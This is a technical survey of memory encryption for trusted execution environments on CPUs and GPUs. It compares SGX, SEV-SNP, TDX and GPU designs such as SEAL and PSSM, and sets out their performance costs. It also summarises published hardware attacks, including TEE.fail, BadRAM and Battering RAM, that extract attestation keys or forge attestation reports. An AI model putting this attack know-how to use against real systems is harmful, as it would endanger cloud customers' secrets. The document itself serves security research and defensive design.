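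The table compares the designs, with the original SGX for reference. "Bus" in the confidentiality column means someone probing the memory wires sees only ciphertext. In every design except the original SGX, this protection is weaker against someone who can watch the same address repeatedly.

| Design | Memory covered | Confidentiality | Integrity against software | Integrity against bus tampering | Freshness | Extra DRAM traffic |
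|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | 128 MB region by default | software and bus | yes | yes | software and bus | MACs, counters and tree nodes |
| SME and TME | up to all memory | bus | no | no | no | none |
| Multi-key TME | up to all memory, with a key per page | bus | no | partial, with optional MAC | no | none |
| SEV and SEV-ES | private pages of virtual machines | hypervisor and bus | no | no | no | none |
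| SEV-SNP | private pages of virtual machines | hypervisor and bus | yes, by the Reverse Map Table | no | software only | table lookups, mostly cached |
| SGX on later Xeons | up to 512 GB per processor | software and bus | yes, by access checks | no | software only | none |
| TDX, logical integrity | private pages of virtual machines | hypervisor and bus | yes, by the ownership bit | no | software only | none if the bit is in error-correction memory |
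| TDX, cryptographic integrity | private pages of virtual machines | hypervisor and bus | yes, by the ownership bit and MAC | partial | software only | none |

Intel's first white paper on TDX puts replay through physical attacks out of scope. AMD also excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, saying they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources.

Intel had shipped replay protection on the bus but withdrew it because it reduced speed and used memory. AMD had never offered it, and said this was because replay attacks are difficult to carry out.

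Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building and the servers. A SEV-SNP customer, who distrusts this company's software, therefore still has to trust its staff not to attach anything to the memory bus.

### MACs in the error-correction bits

Storing MACs in the error-correction bits avoids extra traffic, but leaves fewer bits for repairing errors. A DDR5 server module typically spreads each 64-byte line over eight chips and stores 16 bytes of error-correction data on two more. Servers commonly use a code called chipkill, which can repair the data even if one chip fails completely.

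Synergy, a research design from 2018, keeps this ability and still fits in a 64-bit MAC. Wang and colleagues explain how it works on a DDR5 module. A MAC reveals accidental errors as well as tampering, so it can replace the part of the code that detects errors. It takes up 8 of the 16 bytes. The other 8 hold a parity value for repairs:

Parity = D1 XOR D2 XOR … XOR D8 XOR MAC

D1 to D8 are the parts of the line on the eight data chips. If any one of the nine values on the right is wrong, the engine can recalculate it by XORing the other eight with the parity. The engine has no direct way to identify the wrong value, so it tries each in turn. It first rebuilds D1 and checks whether the MAC now matches. If not, it tries D2, and so on up to the MAC itself.

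A repair can therefore take nine attempts, which matters little because errors are rare. There is a chance of about 1 in 2⁶¹ that a wrong attempt also produces a matching MAC. The engine then cannot tell which candidate is correct, so it reports the error instead of repairing it.

Intel instead stores its shorter MAC alongside a conventional error-correction code, which leaves less space for the code. On a module with 128 error-correction bits per line, a 28-bit MAC takes 22% of them. Intel acknowledges that this makes memory less reliable but doesn't say by how much.

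Both methods need memory with spare bits. On platforms that lack them, Intel has to keep even the single ownership bit in a separate table in DRAM.

### Counter-light Memory Encryption

Wang and colleagues measured a 9% slowdown on irregular programs, although AMD and Intel both expected encryption without counters to have little effect on speed. The slowdown comes from waiting for AES after the ciphertext arrives. AES-128 takes ten sequential rounds, and AES-256 takes 14. When Wang and colleagues scaled the measured delay from 10 to 14 nanoseconds to simulate AES-256, the slowdown rose to 13%. In simulations of programs with regular access patterns, it was only 3.4%.

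Counter-light Memory Encryption (2024) proposes using counter mode for most lines without fetching counters separately on reads. When the engine writes a line, it XORs the line's 32-bit counter into Synergy's parity value, so the counter takes up no extra space. On a read, it XORs the parity with D1 to D8 and the MAC, which cancel out and leave the counter.

The engine still needs a pad, and computing one from the counter at this point would take as long as XTS. Counter-light therefore splits the calculation into one AES operation on the address and another on the counter, then mixes the results. The engine can do the first while it waits for DRAM. For the second, it keeps a 4 KB table of results for 128 counter values. Lines at different addresses can share a counter value, and when the engine raises a counter, it prefers values already in the table. In earlier work, such a table held the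 needed result for at least 90% of cache misses. The data are then ready 0.75 nanoseconds later than without encryption.

The mixing step is new, and its security is less certain than that of AES. Wang and colleagues ran an equation-solving program on the simplest case for more than two months without recovering the hidden values. This makes an easy attack unlikely but doesn't prove the step secure.

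Writes take more work because the engine has to check the counter against an integrity tree before incrementing it. Otherwise, an attacker who had rolled back the counter could make the engine reuse a pad. Reads skip the tree, so an attacker on the bus can still replay old data, as under XTS.

To limit the traffic from writes, the memory controller measures bus use over 100-microsecond periods. If use exceeds 60%, the engine encrypts new writes without counters. It marks these lines with a reserved counter value so that it can decrypt them later.

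In simulations with 25.6 GB/s of memory bandwidth, irregular programs ran at 98% of their unprotected speed on average, and the worst-affected program lost 5%. Average bus use rose from 22% to 36%, so there was usually room for the additional traffic. Wang and colleagues also cite large studies that found median bandwidth use of 10% in cloud servers.

They then cut the bandwidth to a quarter, which left the bus 73% busy. The engine now encrypted 91% of writes without counters, and no program ran more than 1.4% slower than with purely counterless encryption. When they forced the engine to use counters throughout, programs ran 20% slower than with counterless encryption on average, and one ran 51% slower. Counter-light's benefit thus depends on spare bandwidth, so a processor that keeps its memory bus busy would gain little from it.

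## 2021 to 2026: attacks on encrypted memory that lacks freshness

AMD and Intel were able to encrypt all of a server's memory by omitting counters and the integrity tree, but this left two weaknesses. Repeated values produce repeated ciphertext, and old ciphertext stays valid. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers exploited each weakness in working attacks.

Several of these attacks targeted attestation, the signed report on a TEE's code that a remote customer checks before sending secrets. An attacker who obtains the signing key can forge this report for any machine, even one with no protection.

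### Ciphertext visible to the hypervisor

An observer who recognises a repeated block learns little if it holds 16 random bytes, because it could hold any of 2¹²⁸ values. Blocks with few possible values, such as a saved register that holds 0 or 1, are much easier to decode.

Li, Zhang and colleagues exploited such blocks in *CipherLeaks* (2021). SEV-ES saves a virtual machine's encrypted registers at a fixed address, so the hypervisor could compare each copy with earlier ones. The attack recovered private keys for RSA and ECDSA, two common signature methods, from the cryptographic library OpenSSL. The library's code was constant-time, meaning that neither its running time nor the addresses it uses depend on the key, but the ciphertext revealed the values themselves. The attack needed no equipment, and SEV-SNP was also vulnerable.

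AMD responded with an update for third-generation EPYC processors that randomises the saved registers, but the rest of memory kept the weakness. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) describes later attacks on SEV-SNP that extracted keys from constant-time code by observing ordinary memory. Developers can protect software by changing how it stores sensitive values, and researchers have built tools that do this automatically. But needing such changes weakens SEV's main attraction, which is that customers can move existing software into it unchanged.

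In *Heracles* (2025), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde removed the need to wait for a program to repeat a value. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor move a virtual machine's page, which the hardware then re-encrypts for its new address. The researchers used these moves to get unknown data and their own guesses encrypted under the same key and address, then compared the ciphertexts. They recovered passwords and cryptographic keys, again with control of only the hypervisor.

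AMD's ciphertext hiding, available on its Zen 5 EPYC processors, stops both attacks. But it doesn't change the cipher, so the same patterns still appear on the memory wires.

### Ciphertext on the memory bus

For years, attacks on those wires seemed impractical because the equipment was so expensive. Wilke cites an earlier attack on SGX that used a $170,000 interposer. The attack revealed only which addresses an enclave accessed, because SGX still had counters.

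WireTap (2025) brought the cost of such an attack below $1,000. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a passive interposer, which observes memory traffic without changing it, from second-hand electronics and used it to extract an SGX server's attestation key. The server had a third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory, whose version of SGX uses AES-XTS.

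Members of the same group then moved to DDR5, where signals are faster and harder to capture. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer that hobbyists can build for less than $1,000 with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They captured the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals, and attacked a fifth-generation Xeon and a Zen 5 EPYC.

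Their equipment observes only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules, or 16 channels, before SGX or TDX will run. The attacker therefore also needs control of the operating system kernel, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, to place the target data on the observed module. A cloud company has both physical access to the memory and control of the kernel.

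The attack on Intel exploits how signing code processes its secret key. The code prepares a table of values, then uses a few bits of the key at a time to choose an entry. If it uses 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit key requires 64 choices. An attacker who knows each entry's ciphertext can recognise the chosen one and learn 4 bits of the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered the whole key from a single signing operation.

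This key, which an Intel machine uses to certify its own attestation keys, let them sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. The machine's status was "UpToDate", so customers had no warning.

Moving this one key to a safer place wouldn't have been enough. Chuang and colleagues also read a private key directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain system that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. With that key, they could obtain the network's master key. On the AMD machine, they extracted an OpenSSL signing key from a confidential virtual machine, even though that processor generation has ciphertext hiding.

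Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for offering no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (a change to the processor's internal instructions) cannot alter the encryption engine. These processors will have the weakness for as long as they are in use.

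### Putting old ciphertext back

A hypervisor can't replay data under SEV-SNP unless it bypasses the check that blocks its writes. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) bypassed this check with about $10 of equipment.

Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the server at startup. BadRAM changes this information so that the module appears twice as large as it is. The processor then uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores the extra bit. As a result, two different addresses, called aliases, refer to the same memory location. The hypervisor can therefore write to a virtual machine's memory using an address of its own, and the write passes the access check.

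According to Wilke, the attacker needs root privileges (full control of the host's software) and physical access to one module, once. The rest of the attack runs in software, and no extra hardware stays in the machine. An employee could alter the module, or a supplier could do it before delivery. Two of the DDR4 modules the researchers bought left the chip unlocked, so software alone might have been able to change it, although neither module fitted the test servers.

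On a third-generation EPYC with DDR4, the attackers could restore old ciphertext in a virtual machine's memory and rewrite the Reverse Map Table, which AMD stores unencrypted. They then defeated attestation. When a virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor hashes its initial contents for the attestation report and stores the encrypted hash in DRAM. The attackers recorded this encrypted hash from a genuine virtual machine, started a copy with a backdoor, and replaced the copy's encrypted hash with the recorded one. The customer saw a valid report and sent the disk encryption key to the backdoored machine. In 2016, Gueron had used nearly the same attack to explain why SGX needed replay protection.

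The attack depended on the key that the security processor uses to encrypt the hashes of all virtual machines, because the processor replaces that key only when the server restarts. Each virtual machine also gets a new key of its own, but old data encrypted under that key would decrypt to garbage in the next virtual machine.

Intel's later SGX and TDX already searched for aliases at startup, which protected them from BadRAM. AMD added a similar check to the firmware of its third- and fourth-generation EPYCs. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, customers can use a bit in the attestation report to confirm that the check has found no aliases since the last reset. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock the configuration chip.

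A check at startup can't detect an alias that appears later. Battering RAM (2025), from the same group, places a DDR4 interposer between the processor and the memory module. The interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects addresses while the machine runs. KU Leuven puts its cost at under 50 euros. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) confirms that the attack defeats the new firmware defences.

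On Intel processors, Battering RAM extracted SGX's platform provisioning key, according to cysecstream (2026). All SGX enclaves share one memory key, so replaying old ciphertext can also break confidentiality. Ciphertext from a victim's enclave decrypts correctly in an enclave the attacker controls if it is written back to the same address. On AMD processors, the attack threatens both confidentiality and integrity, but AMD again plans no fix, as it states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

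Aliasing is also a problem outside Intel and AMD servers. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used it on Arm processors to compromise both the Linux kernel and Arm's TrustZone TEE from an ordinary program without kernel access.

### What counters and a tree would have stopped

| Attack | Processor and memory | Access | Equipment | Property that failed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
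| CipherLeaks | EPYC up to the third generation, any DRAM | hypervisor | none | confidentiality | OpenSSL private keys |
| Heracles | EPYC with SEV-SNP, any DRAM | hypervisor | none | confidentiality | passwords and keys |
| WireTap | third-generation Xeon, DDR4 | host software and memory bus | under $1,000 | confidentiality | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | fifth-generation Xeon and Zen 5 EPYC, DDR5 | host software and memory bus | under $1,000 | confidentiality | key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation |
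| BadRAM | third-generation EPYC, DDR4 | host software and one module, once | about $10 | integrity and freshness | false SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | third-generation Xeon and EPYC, DDR4 | host software and memory bus | under €50 | freshness, then confidentiality | SGX provisioning key |

SGX's original counters and tree would have prevented the main result of all six attacks. For CipherLeaks, Heracles, WireTap and TEE.fail, the counters would have been enough as long as an attacker could not roll them back. BadRAM and Battering RAM restore old data, which the tree detects.

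Wilke describes an analysis of BadRAM on an older Core i3 with the original SGX, whose engine defeated the replay. The alias still let the attackers watch the ciphertext. Because the ciphertext changes at every write, they could see exactly which 64-byte lines an enclave had written, though not what it wrote. A program whose choice of addresses depends on a secret would therefore still leak information about that secret under full protection.

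De Meulemeester and colleagues consider two remedies sound in principle. One is strong cryptography like that of the original SGX, which Intel, AMD and Arm have all given up in their larger systems. The other is highly integrated memory, which the researchers describe as inflexible and limited in size.

### AES-XTS on HBM

WireTap, TEE.fail, BadRAM and Battering RAM all relied on removable memory modules, so they don't show that the same attacks would work on HBM, which is highly integrated. CipherLeaks and Heracles relied on the hypervisor's ability to read ciphertext, and a GPU can prevent this by blocking the host's access to its memory, whether or not that memory is encrypted.

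If an attacker could reach the wires inside the package, AES-XTS would stop them from reading the data directly but would leave the same two weaknesses as on a server.

Repeated ciphertext would probably reveal little about a model's weights directly. The GPU writes them once and then only reads them, and a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, too many to guess together. Intermediate results are more exposed because the GPU repeatedly writes them to the same buffers, and a block of zeros would produce the same ciphertext each time it was written to the same address. An attacker can use such patterns to recover the weights. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels.

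Replay would let an attacker restore old data wherever the key and address were unchanged. If a customer replaced a faulty model with a corrected one in the same buffer, the attacker could put parts of the faulty model back, and the GPU would decrypt them without an error, even if it checked MACs. A new key for every customer session would keep one customer's data from decrypting in another's session, but would not prevent replay within a session.

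### A false host with a genuine GPU

A customer using a confidential GPU relies on two attestations. The GPU signs a report that it is genuine and in confidential mode, and the host processor signs a report that the virtual machine controlling the GPU is protected. The virtual machine must be trustworthy because it handles the model and the customer's data in plaintext before encrypting them for the GPU.

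Chuang and colleagues broke this arrangement without attacking a GPU. They used the stolen Intel key to sign a false report for a machine without TEE protection, then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both reports passed verification. They demonstrated this on a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, while the workloads ran with no protection.

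In such a case, the customer's data never have to reach a confidential GPU. Encrypted HBM with counters and a full integrity tree would not have helped, because the attacker would already have the plaintext on the host.

An attacker can also forge attestation reports without access to the memory bus. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which a third-generation EPYC derives its attestation keys. They took control of AMD's security processor through a flaw in how it loads firmware, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses that hold the secret. An attacker who has the secret can sign valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. This attack doesn't involve memory encryption, but it leaves the GPU's customer in the same position.

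In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) try to make attestation reports harder to forge or relay by proving where a machine is. Standard reports don't include a location, so one from a server in someone's garage looks like one from a guarded data centre. Their design ties the processor's report to a second report from a security chip certified by the cloud provider, and checks that both come from the same machine. They built it for TDX on Google Cloud. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

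These checks keep out an operator who runs servers at home, but customers still have to trust the data centre's staff. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes once someone is at the server.

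## 2018 to 2021: processor designs tried on GPUs, and the first GPU-specific remedies

The first designs for confidential computing on GPUs left the GPU's own memory in plaintext and addressed attacks that need no physical access. A driver in the host's operating system sends the GPU its commands, so anyone who controls that system can read a customer's data on the GPU or replace the program running there.

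*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) took this power away from the driver. The driver has to allocate memory through the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives the host's instructions. The command processor records which program owns each piece of memory and rejects any request that would open it to another program. Commands and data cross the PCIe link encrypted. Volos and colleagues emulated the new hardware on NVIDIA Titan cards, where machine-learning programs ran 17% to 33% slower, mainly because of the encrypted transfers.

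They left the memory unencrypted for two reasons. Recent server GPUs had stacked memory inside the package, and they judged it extremely hard for an attacker to open the package and tap the connections. They also expected an encryption engine and a hash tree to use a lot of memory capacity and bandwidth. They never measured this overhead, and the design didn't require them to, because an attacker who can't reach the connections can't read the plaintext on them.

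*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a system designed to protect GPUs without changing them. HIX moves the driver into an SGX enclave and changes the processor and its PCIe hardware so that the operating system cannot redirect traffic meant for the GPU. Programs ran 26% slower on average. Because the GPU is unchanged, the threat model excludes physical attacks on its memory and on the PCIe link.

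Two research groups called this a gap. *Common Counters* (Na, Lee and colleagues) points out that Graviton's assumption holds only for stacked memory, while many GPUs use GDDR and integrated GPUs share the processor's DDR. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) adds that GDDR chips are easy to reach, since technicians commonly replace faulty ones. This is a good argument for encrypting GDDR, but it hardly applies to HBM. The only objection in *PSSM* that also applies to HBM is that Rowhammer could flip bits even in stacked memory, a threat that calls for integrity checks more than encryption.

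### SEAL and the shortage of encryption engines

Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, considered an attacker who owns a self-driving car and can take it apart and tap the wires to its GPU's GDDR memory to steal the neural network. They simulated an old NVIDIA card, the GTX 480, with one encryption engine in each of its six memory controllers. Each engine handled 8 GB/s, a middling figure among published designs, for a total of 48 GB/s. The simulated memory could transfer 177 GB/s over 384 data wires running at 3.7 gigabits per second each. Because all data had to pass through the engines, the GPU could use only about a quarter of that bandwidth.

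Matrix multiplication ran 45% to 54% slower, and three image-recognition networks ran 30% to 38% slower. Counter mode caused 31% to 35% more memory accesses than direct encryption but was only slightly slower, because the encryption engines were the bottleneck and the DRAM had spare capacity.

Zuo and colleagues chose to encrypt less data rather than add enough encryption engines to match the memory's bandwidth, because the engines would have taken up too much chip area. The engines they surveyed took up between 1.1 and 6.6 square millimetres each. With 8 GB/s engines of 1.4 square millimetres, matching the memory would have taken 23 engines and 32 square millimetres.

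Their scheme, SEAL, exploits the structure of a convolutional layer, the main building block of these networks. The layer's input consists of channels, and each row of its weight matrix applies to one channel. With two channels, the output is

Y = X1·W1 + X2·W2

where X1 and X2 are the input channels and W1 and W2 the rows of weights. SEAL adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row and encrypts the rows with the largest sums, because small weights affect the output least.

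SEAL also encrypts every input channel that belongs to an encrypted row of weights, because an attacker who sees a layer's whole input and output could otherwise solve for the encrypted weights. If a weight row W1 and its input channel X1 are both secret, the attacker can work out the product X1·W1 from the other values but cannot separate the two factors.

SEAL encrypts half the rows in most layers. It fully encrypts a few layers at the beginning and end of the network, where the attacker may know the input or the output. It also stores each line's counter in an extra DRAM chip, so that one access returns the data and its counter. With both measures, the networks ran 5% to 7% slower than without encryption.

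Anyone who taps the bus can still read half the weights in most layers. Zuo and colleagues tested how much this would help an attacker steal a network. They trained networks to sort small images into ten categories, then gave the attacker a tenth of the training images and the victim network's outputs for 40,000 artificial images. The attacker copied the readable weights, set the rest to random values, and retrained only those.

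An exact copy of the network was right 94% of the time, and a copy trained without any stolen weights was right 75% of the time. When SEAL encrypted 20% of the weights, the attacker's copy was right 80% of the time. When it encrypted 40% or more, the stolen weights gave the attacker almost no advantage. Zuo and colleagues chose to encrypt 50% because of a second test, in which the attacker used the copy to design slightly altered images that would fool the original network.

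These tests show that one method of attack gained little from the exposed weights, not that the weights are harmless. In some cases, the altered images fooled the original network less often than images designed without any stolen weights. An attacker can always ignore stolen weights, so this method must have used them badly. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights disturbed the retraining. An attacker who used them only as a starting point and adjusted them too might do better. SEAL also has no MACs or tree, so it doesn't protect against someone who changes the memory.

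### How metadata fills the bus

In 2021, Yuan and colleagues removed the engine bottleneck with 64 pipelined AES units of 13.6 GB/s each, enough to match the simulated GPU's bandwidth of 868 GB/s. They put each unit's area at 0.0036 square millimetres, about 1/300 that of the smallest engine in Zuo and colleagues' survey. Newer manufacturing explains part of the difference. But Yuan and colleagues took the area from one published circuit and assumed the throughput separately, without showing that the same circuit achieves both.

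They ran 14 benchmark programs, including graph searches, image processing and fluid simulation, for four million clock cycles each, or about 3.5 milliseconds. With counter-mode encryption, MACs and an integrity tree, the slowdown depended on how busy the memory bus was without protection. The fluid simulation lbm, which used 58% of the bandwidth without protection, lost 91% of its speed. Three programs that used less than 2% of the bandwidth lost almost no speed, although metadata made up 63% to 75% of their memory traffic. On average, MAC reads accounted for 26% of all traffic and counter reads for 22%.

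Yuan and colleagues then measured the parts of the protection separately. The designs that used counter-mode encryption or MACs had at most 6 KB of metadata cache per memory partition.

| Protection | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption, 40-cycle delay | 1.3% |
| Direct encryption, 160-cycle delay | 5.9% |
| Counter mode alone | 33.1% |
| Counter mode with tree | 43.9% |
| Direct encryption with MACs | 42.7% |
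| Counter mode with MACs and tree | 63.5% |
| Direct encryption with MACs and tree | 71.9% |

If a design needs only confidentiality, direct encryption has far less overhead than counter mode because it adds no traffic. If the design also needs freshness, counter mode is the better choice because its tree over the counters takes 2.1 MB for 4 GB of data, compared with 17.1 MB for a tree over the MACs.

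The MACs in these tests were also weak. Each 32 bytes of data had only a 16-bit MAC, which a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. Longer MACs would have caused still more traffic.

### Sectored caches and repeated misses

Part of the metadata traffic was avoidable. GPU caches typically divide each 128-byte line into four 32-byte sectors and fetch only the sectors that a program requests, which saves bandwidth when the program needs a few scattered bytes.

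When a program reads memory sequentially, it requests all four sectors of a line in quick succession, and each request misses the second-level cache separately. All four misses need the same counter line and the same MAC line. The first miss requests this metadata from DRAM. The other three occur before the metadata reaches the cache, so each requests it from DRAM again.

Yuan and colleagues found that such repeats made up 65% of counter misses, 60% of MAC misses and 86% of tree misses. The remedy is a standard cache component called a miss-status handling register, which records a request in progress so that later misses for the same line can wait for its result. They chose 64 registers for each metadata cache. The average slowdown of 65.9% came from a design without these registers, and the 63.5% in the table came from one that had them.

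Earlier work on processors had found that one shared cache for all kinds of metadata worked best. On the simulated GPU, three separate caches with the same total size worked better. GPU programs often stream through large arrays, which constantly brings in new metadata. One MAC line covers 16 data lines and one counter line covers 128, so a stream brings in eight MAC lines for every counter line. In a shared cache, the MAC lines push out counters and tree nodes that the GPU is still using.

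Sharing the cache raised the miss rate for counters only slightly, from 22.8% to 24.0%, and for tree nodes from 4.0% to 5.9%. But it made metadata write-back traffic about 1.5 times as high, because a changed counter line must be written to DRAM when it is evicted, and updating its parent in the tree can evict another changed line.

Even with 6 MB of cache for metadata, as much as the GPU's entire second-level cache, the average slowdown was still 46%. A program that reads each piece of data only once keeps needing new metadata, so keeping more old metadata on the chip doesn't help.

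### Common Counters

Na and colleagues reduced the number of counters that a GPU has to fetch. They recorded the memory accesses of programs on real GPUs and counted how often each line in a region was written. In many regions, every line had received the same number of writes. Often that number was one, because the host had copied the data in and the GPU only read it. In other cases, the GPU had rewritten every element of an array.

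In the benchmark programs, an average of 62% of 32 KB regions were uniform, compared with only 27% of 2 MB regions. Seven complete applications, including neural networks and a fluid simulation, gave similar averages. The uniform regions of any one program had at most five different counts.

The recordings counted writes by the GPU's cores. The encryption counter rises only when a line leaves the second-level cache, so uniform writes by the cores don't guarantee uniform counters. Na and colleagues' design therefore checks the actual counters.

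1. When a program starts, the GPU gives its memory a new key and sets all its counters to zero. The new key ensures that restarting the count does not repeat an old pad.
2. The GPU divides memory into segments of 128 KB and keeps a map with four bits for each segment. These bits either select one of 15 common counters stored on the chip or mark the segment as "invalid".
3. After the host has copied in data, and again whenever a kernel (a function launched on the GPU) finishes, the GPU scans the counters of the regions that have changed. If all the counters in a segment are equal, its map entry points to a common counter with that value.
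4. When a read misses the second-level cache, the encryption engine looks at the map first. If the entry is valid, the engine uses the common counter and fetches nothing. Otherwise, it looks for the line's own counter in the counter cache and, if necessary, in DRAM.
5. When a changed line leaves the second-level cache, the engine raises the line's own counter, updates the tree as usual, and marks the segment as invalid.

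Suppose the host copies a 128 KB array to the GPU. The array fills one segment of 1,024 lines, whose counters all go from 0 to 1, and the scan assigns the segment a common counter of 1. A kernel then starts rewriting the array. When the GPU writes back the first line, the segment becomes invalid, and reads use the ordinary counters. If every line has been written back once by the next scan, all the counters are 2 and the segment gets a common counter again, but if only half have, the segment stays invalid.

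Programs that behave irregularly lose the shortcut but remain protected, because the line counters and the tree stay in place.

A 128-byte line of the map covers 32 MB of data, while a line of counters of the same size covers 16 KB. In the simulation, a 1 KB map cache could therefore cover 256 MB of data, compared with 2 MB for the 16 KB counter cache. Scanning took at most 0.4% of the running time in the six programs for which Na and colleagues give figures.

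Na and colleagues tested the design on a simulated TITAN X, an NVIDIA card with GDDR5X memory, using 28 benchmark programs. The baseline used split counters, an integrity tree and separately stored MACs. With it, programs lost an average of about 23% of their unprotected speed, and the worst-affected program lost 78%. According to their presentation, removing only the MAC traffic recovered 2.4 percentage points of the average loss, and perfect counter caching alone recovered 11.8. Both together recovered 22.4 points, nearly all of it.

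The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains because each problem limits the benefit of fixing the other. Programs wait for missing counters whether or not MACs also use the bus. Once the counters are available, the GPU requests data faster, and MAC traffic becomes the limit.

Common counters address only the first problem. With separately stored MACs, programs still ran 13.9% slower on average. Na and colleagues emphasise a much lower slowdown of 2.9%, which they obtained by assuming that MACs travel with the data in error-correction chips, as in Synergy, and so add no traffic. Under the same assumption, ordinary split counters slowed programs by 20.7% and morphable counters by 11.5%.

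GDDR boards normally lack the spare chips that Synergy needs, so 13.9% is the more realistic figure for the card that Na and colleagues simulated. They showed that a GPU can avoid most counter traffic, but did not settle where to store the MACs.

### PSSM and partitioned memory

A GPU divides consecutive memory addresses into small pieces and spreads them across its memory controllers' partitions to keep all the controllers busy. In the GPU that Yuan, Solihin and Zhou simulated, each piece is 256 bytes, or two lines.

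This layout conflicts with split counters. One counter line serves 128 consecutive data lines, which may be spread over all 32 partitions. Every controller needs the counter line, but none can read another's partition. If each keeps its own copy, the duplicates multiply the space and bandwidth that counters use. The copies also become inconsistent when a minor counter overflow in one partition changes the major counter, and the controllers have no link for synchronizing them.

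Yuan and colleagues tried larger pieces of 16 KB each, which would keep all the lines that share a counter line in the same partition. But too many multiprocessors then accessed the same partition at once, and programs ran 29% slower even without encryption.

Their design, called PSSM for "partitioned and sectored security metadata", leaves the data where they are and numbers the lines separately in each partition. If the GPU assigns pieces to the 32 partitions in turn, a line with number n has

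partition = ⌊n/2⌋ mod 32

local number = 2 × ⌊n/64⌋ + (n mod 2)

Line 130 is therefore line 4 of partition 1. The first six lines of that partition have the global numbers 2, 3, 66, 67, 130 and 131. PSSM groups counters by local number, so a controller finds all the counters it needs in its own partition. Each partition also has its own tree, with the root in its controller. The engine includes the partition number when it computes a pad, because otherwise line 4 of one partition could have the same pad as line 4 of another.

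PSSM also adapts the counters to sectored caches. In an ordinary counter line, the major counter is in the first of the four sectors, so a controller that needs a minor counter from another sector has to fetch both sectors. PSSM gives each 32-byte sector its own 32-bit major counter and 32 minor counters of 7 bits. An overflow then affects 32 lines instead of 128. But the tree's hashes cover whole counter lines, so checking one sector still requires all four. With a tree, per-sector counters therefore save bandwidth only on writes.

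Designers face a similar choice with MACs. One MAC per sector lets the GPU fetch and check sectors individually, but quadruples the number of MACs. With one MAC per line, the GPU must fetch the whole line on every miss. Yuan and colleagues tried both on 16 benchmark programs.

| Design | MAC bytes per 128 bytes of data | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design, 2-byte MAC per sector | 8 | 59.2% |
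| PSSM, 8-byte MAC per sector | 32 | 42.0% |
| PSSM, 4-byte MAC per sector | 16 | 31.1% |
| PSSM, 8-byte MAC per line | 8 | 19.1% |
| PSSM, 4-byte MAC per line | 4 | 16.8% |

PSSM with an 8-byte MAC per line stores the same amount of MAC data as the processor design, so the fall from 59.2% to 19.1% comes from better organisation. The 19.1% figure is also the fairest to quote for PSSM, since shortening the MAC to 4 bytes saves only two more percentage points and weakens the protection.

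Yuan and colleagues defend the 4-byte MAC by arguing that the GPU restarts after a failed check, so an attacker gets one guess per restart, with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success. They also argue that every kernel uses a new key. This is less convincing for a neural network whose weights stay in memory between kernels, because the GPU would have to re-encrypt the weights or recompute their MACs each time.

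MACs remained the main bottleneck in PSSM. Without MACs or a tree, the average slowdown was 5.2%, compared with 29.5% for the processor design. But counter mode without a tree is unsafe if an attacker can roll back counters, and direct encryption had caused a similar or smaller slowdown without that weakness.

PSSM and common counters solve different problems, and Yuan and colleagues note that a GPU could use both. Neither paper tests the combination.

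### Why the percentages are hard to compare

| Work | Simulated GPU and bandwidth | Protection | Processor design | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | GTX 480, 177 GB/s | encryption | 30–38% | 5–7%, with half the weights exposed in most layers |
| 2021 analysis | Volta, 868 GB/s | encryption, MACs and tree | 65.9% | none |
| Common Counters | TITAN X, about 480 GB/s | encryption, MACs and tree | about 23% | 13.9% |
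| Common Counters, MACs without traffic | TITAN X, about 480 GB/s | encryption, MACs and tree | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| PSSM | Volta, 868 GB/s | encryption, MACs and tree | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| PSSM, encryption only | Volta, 868 GB/s | encryption | 29.5% | 5.2% |

Common Counters reports a much smaller slowdown than PSSM (2.9% against 16.8%), but it also had a smaller slowdown to reduce. Similar processor designs, with split counters, MACs and a tree, slowed its TITAN X model by about 23% and PSSM's Volta model by about 60%.

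One reason is that the two groups tested different programs, and an average depends heavily on how many of them keep the memory bus busy. Another is that they modelled the hardware differently. Yuan and colleagues gave every partition its own metadata caches, which filled with duplicate counters. Na and colleagues describe a single counter cache for the whole GPU, which avoids this duplication. PSSM therefore removes an overhead that Na and colleagues' baseline never included.

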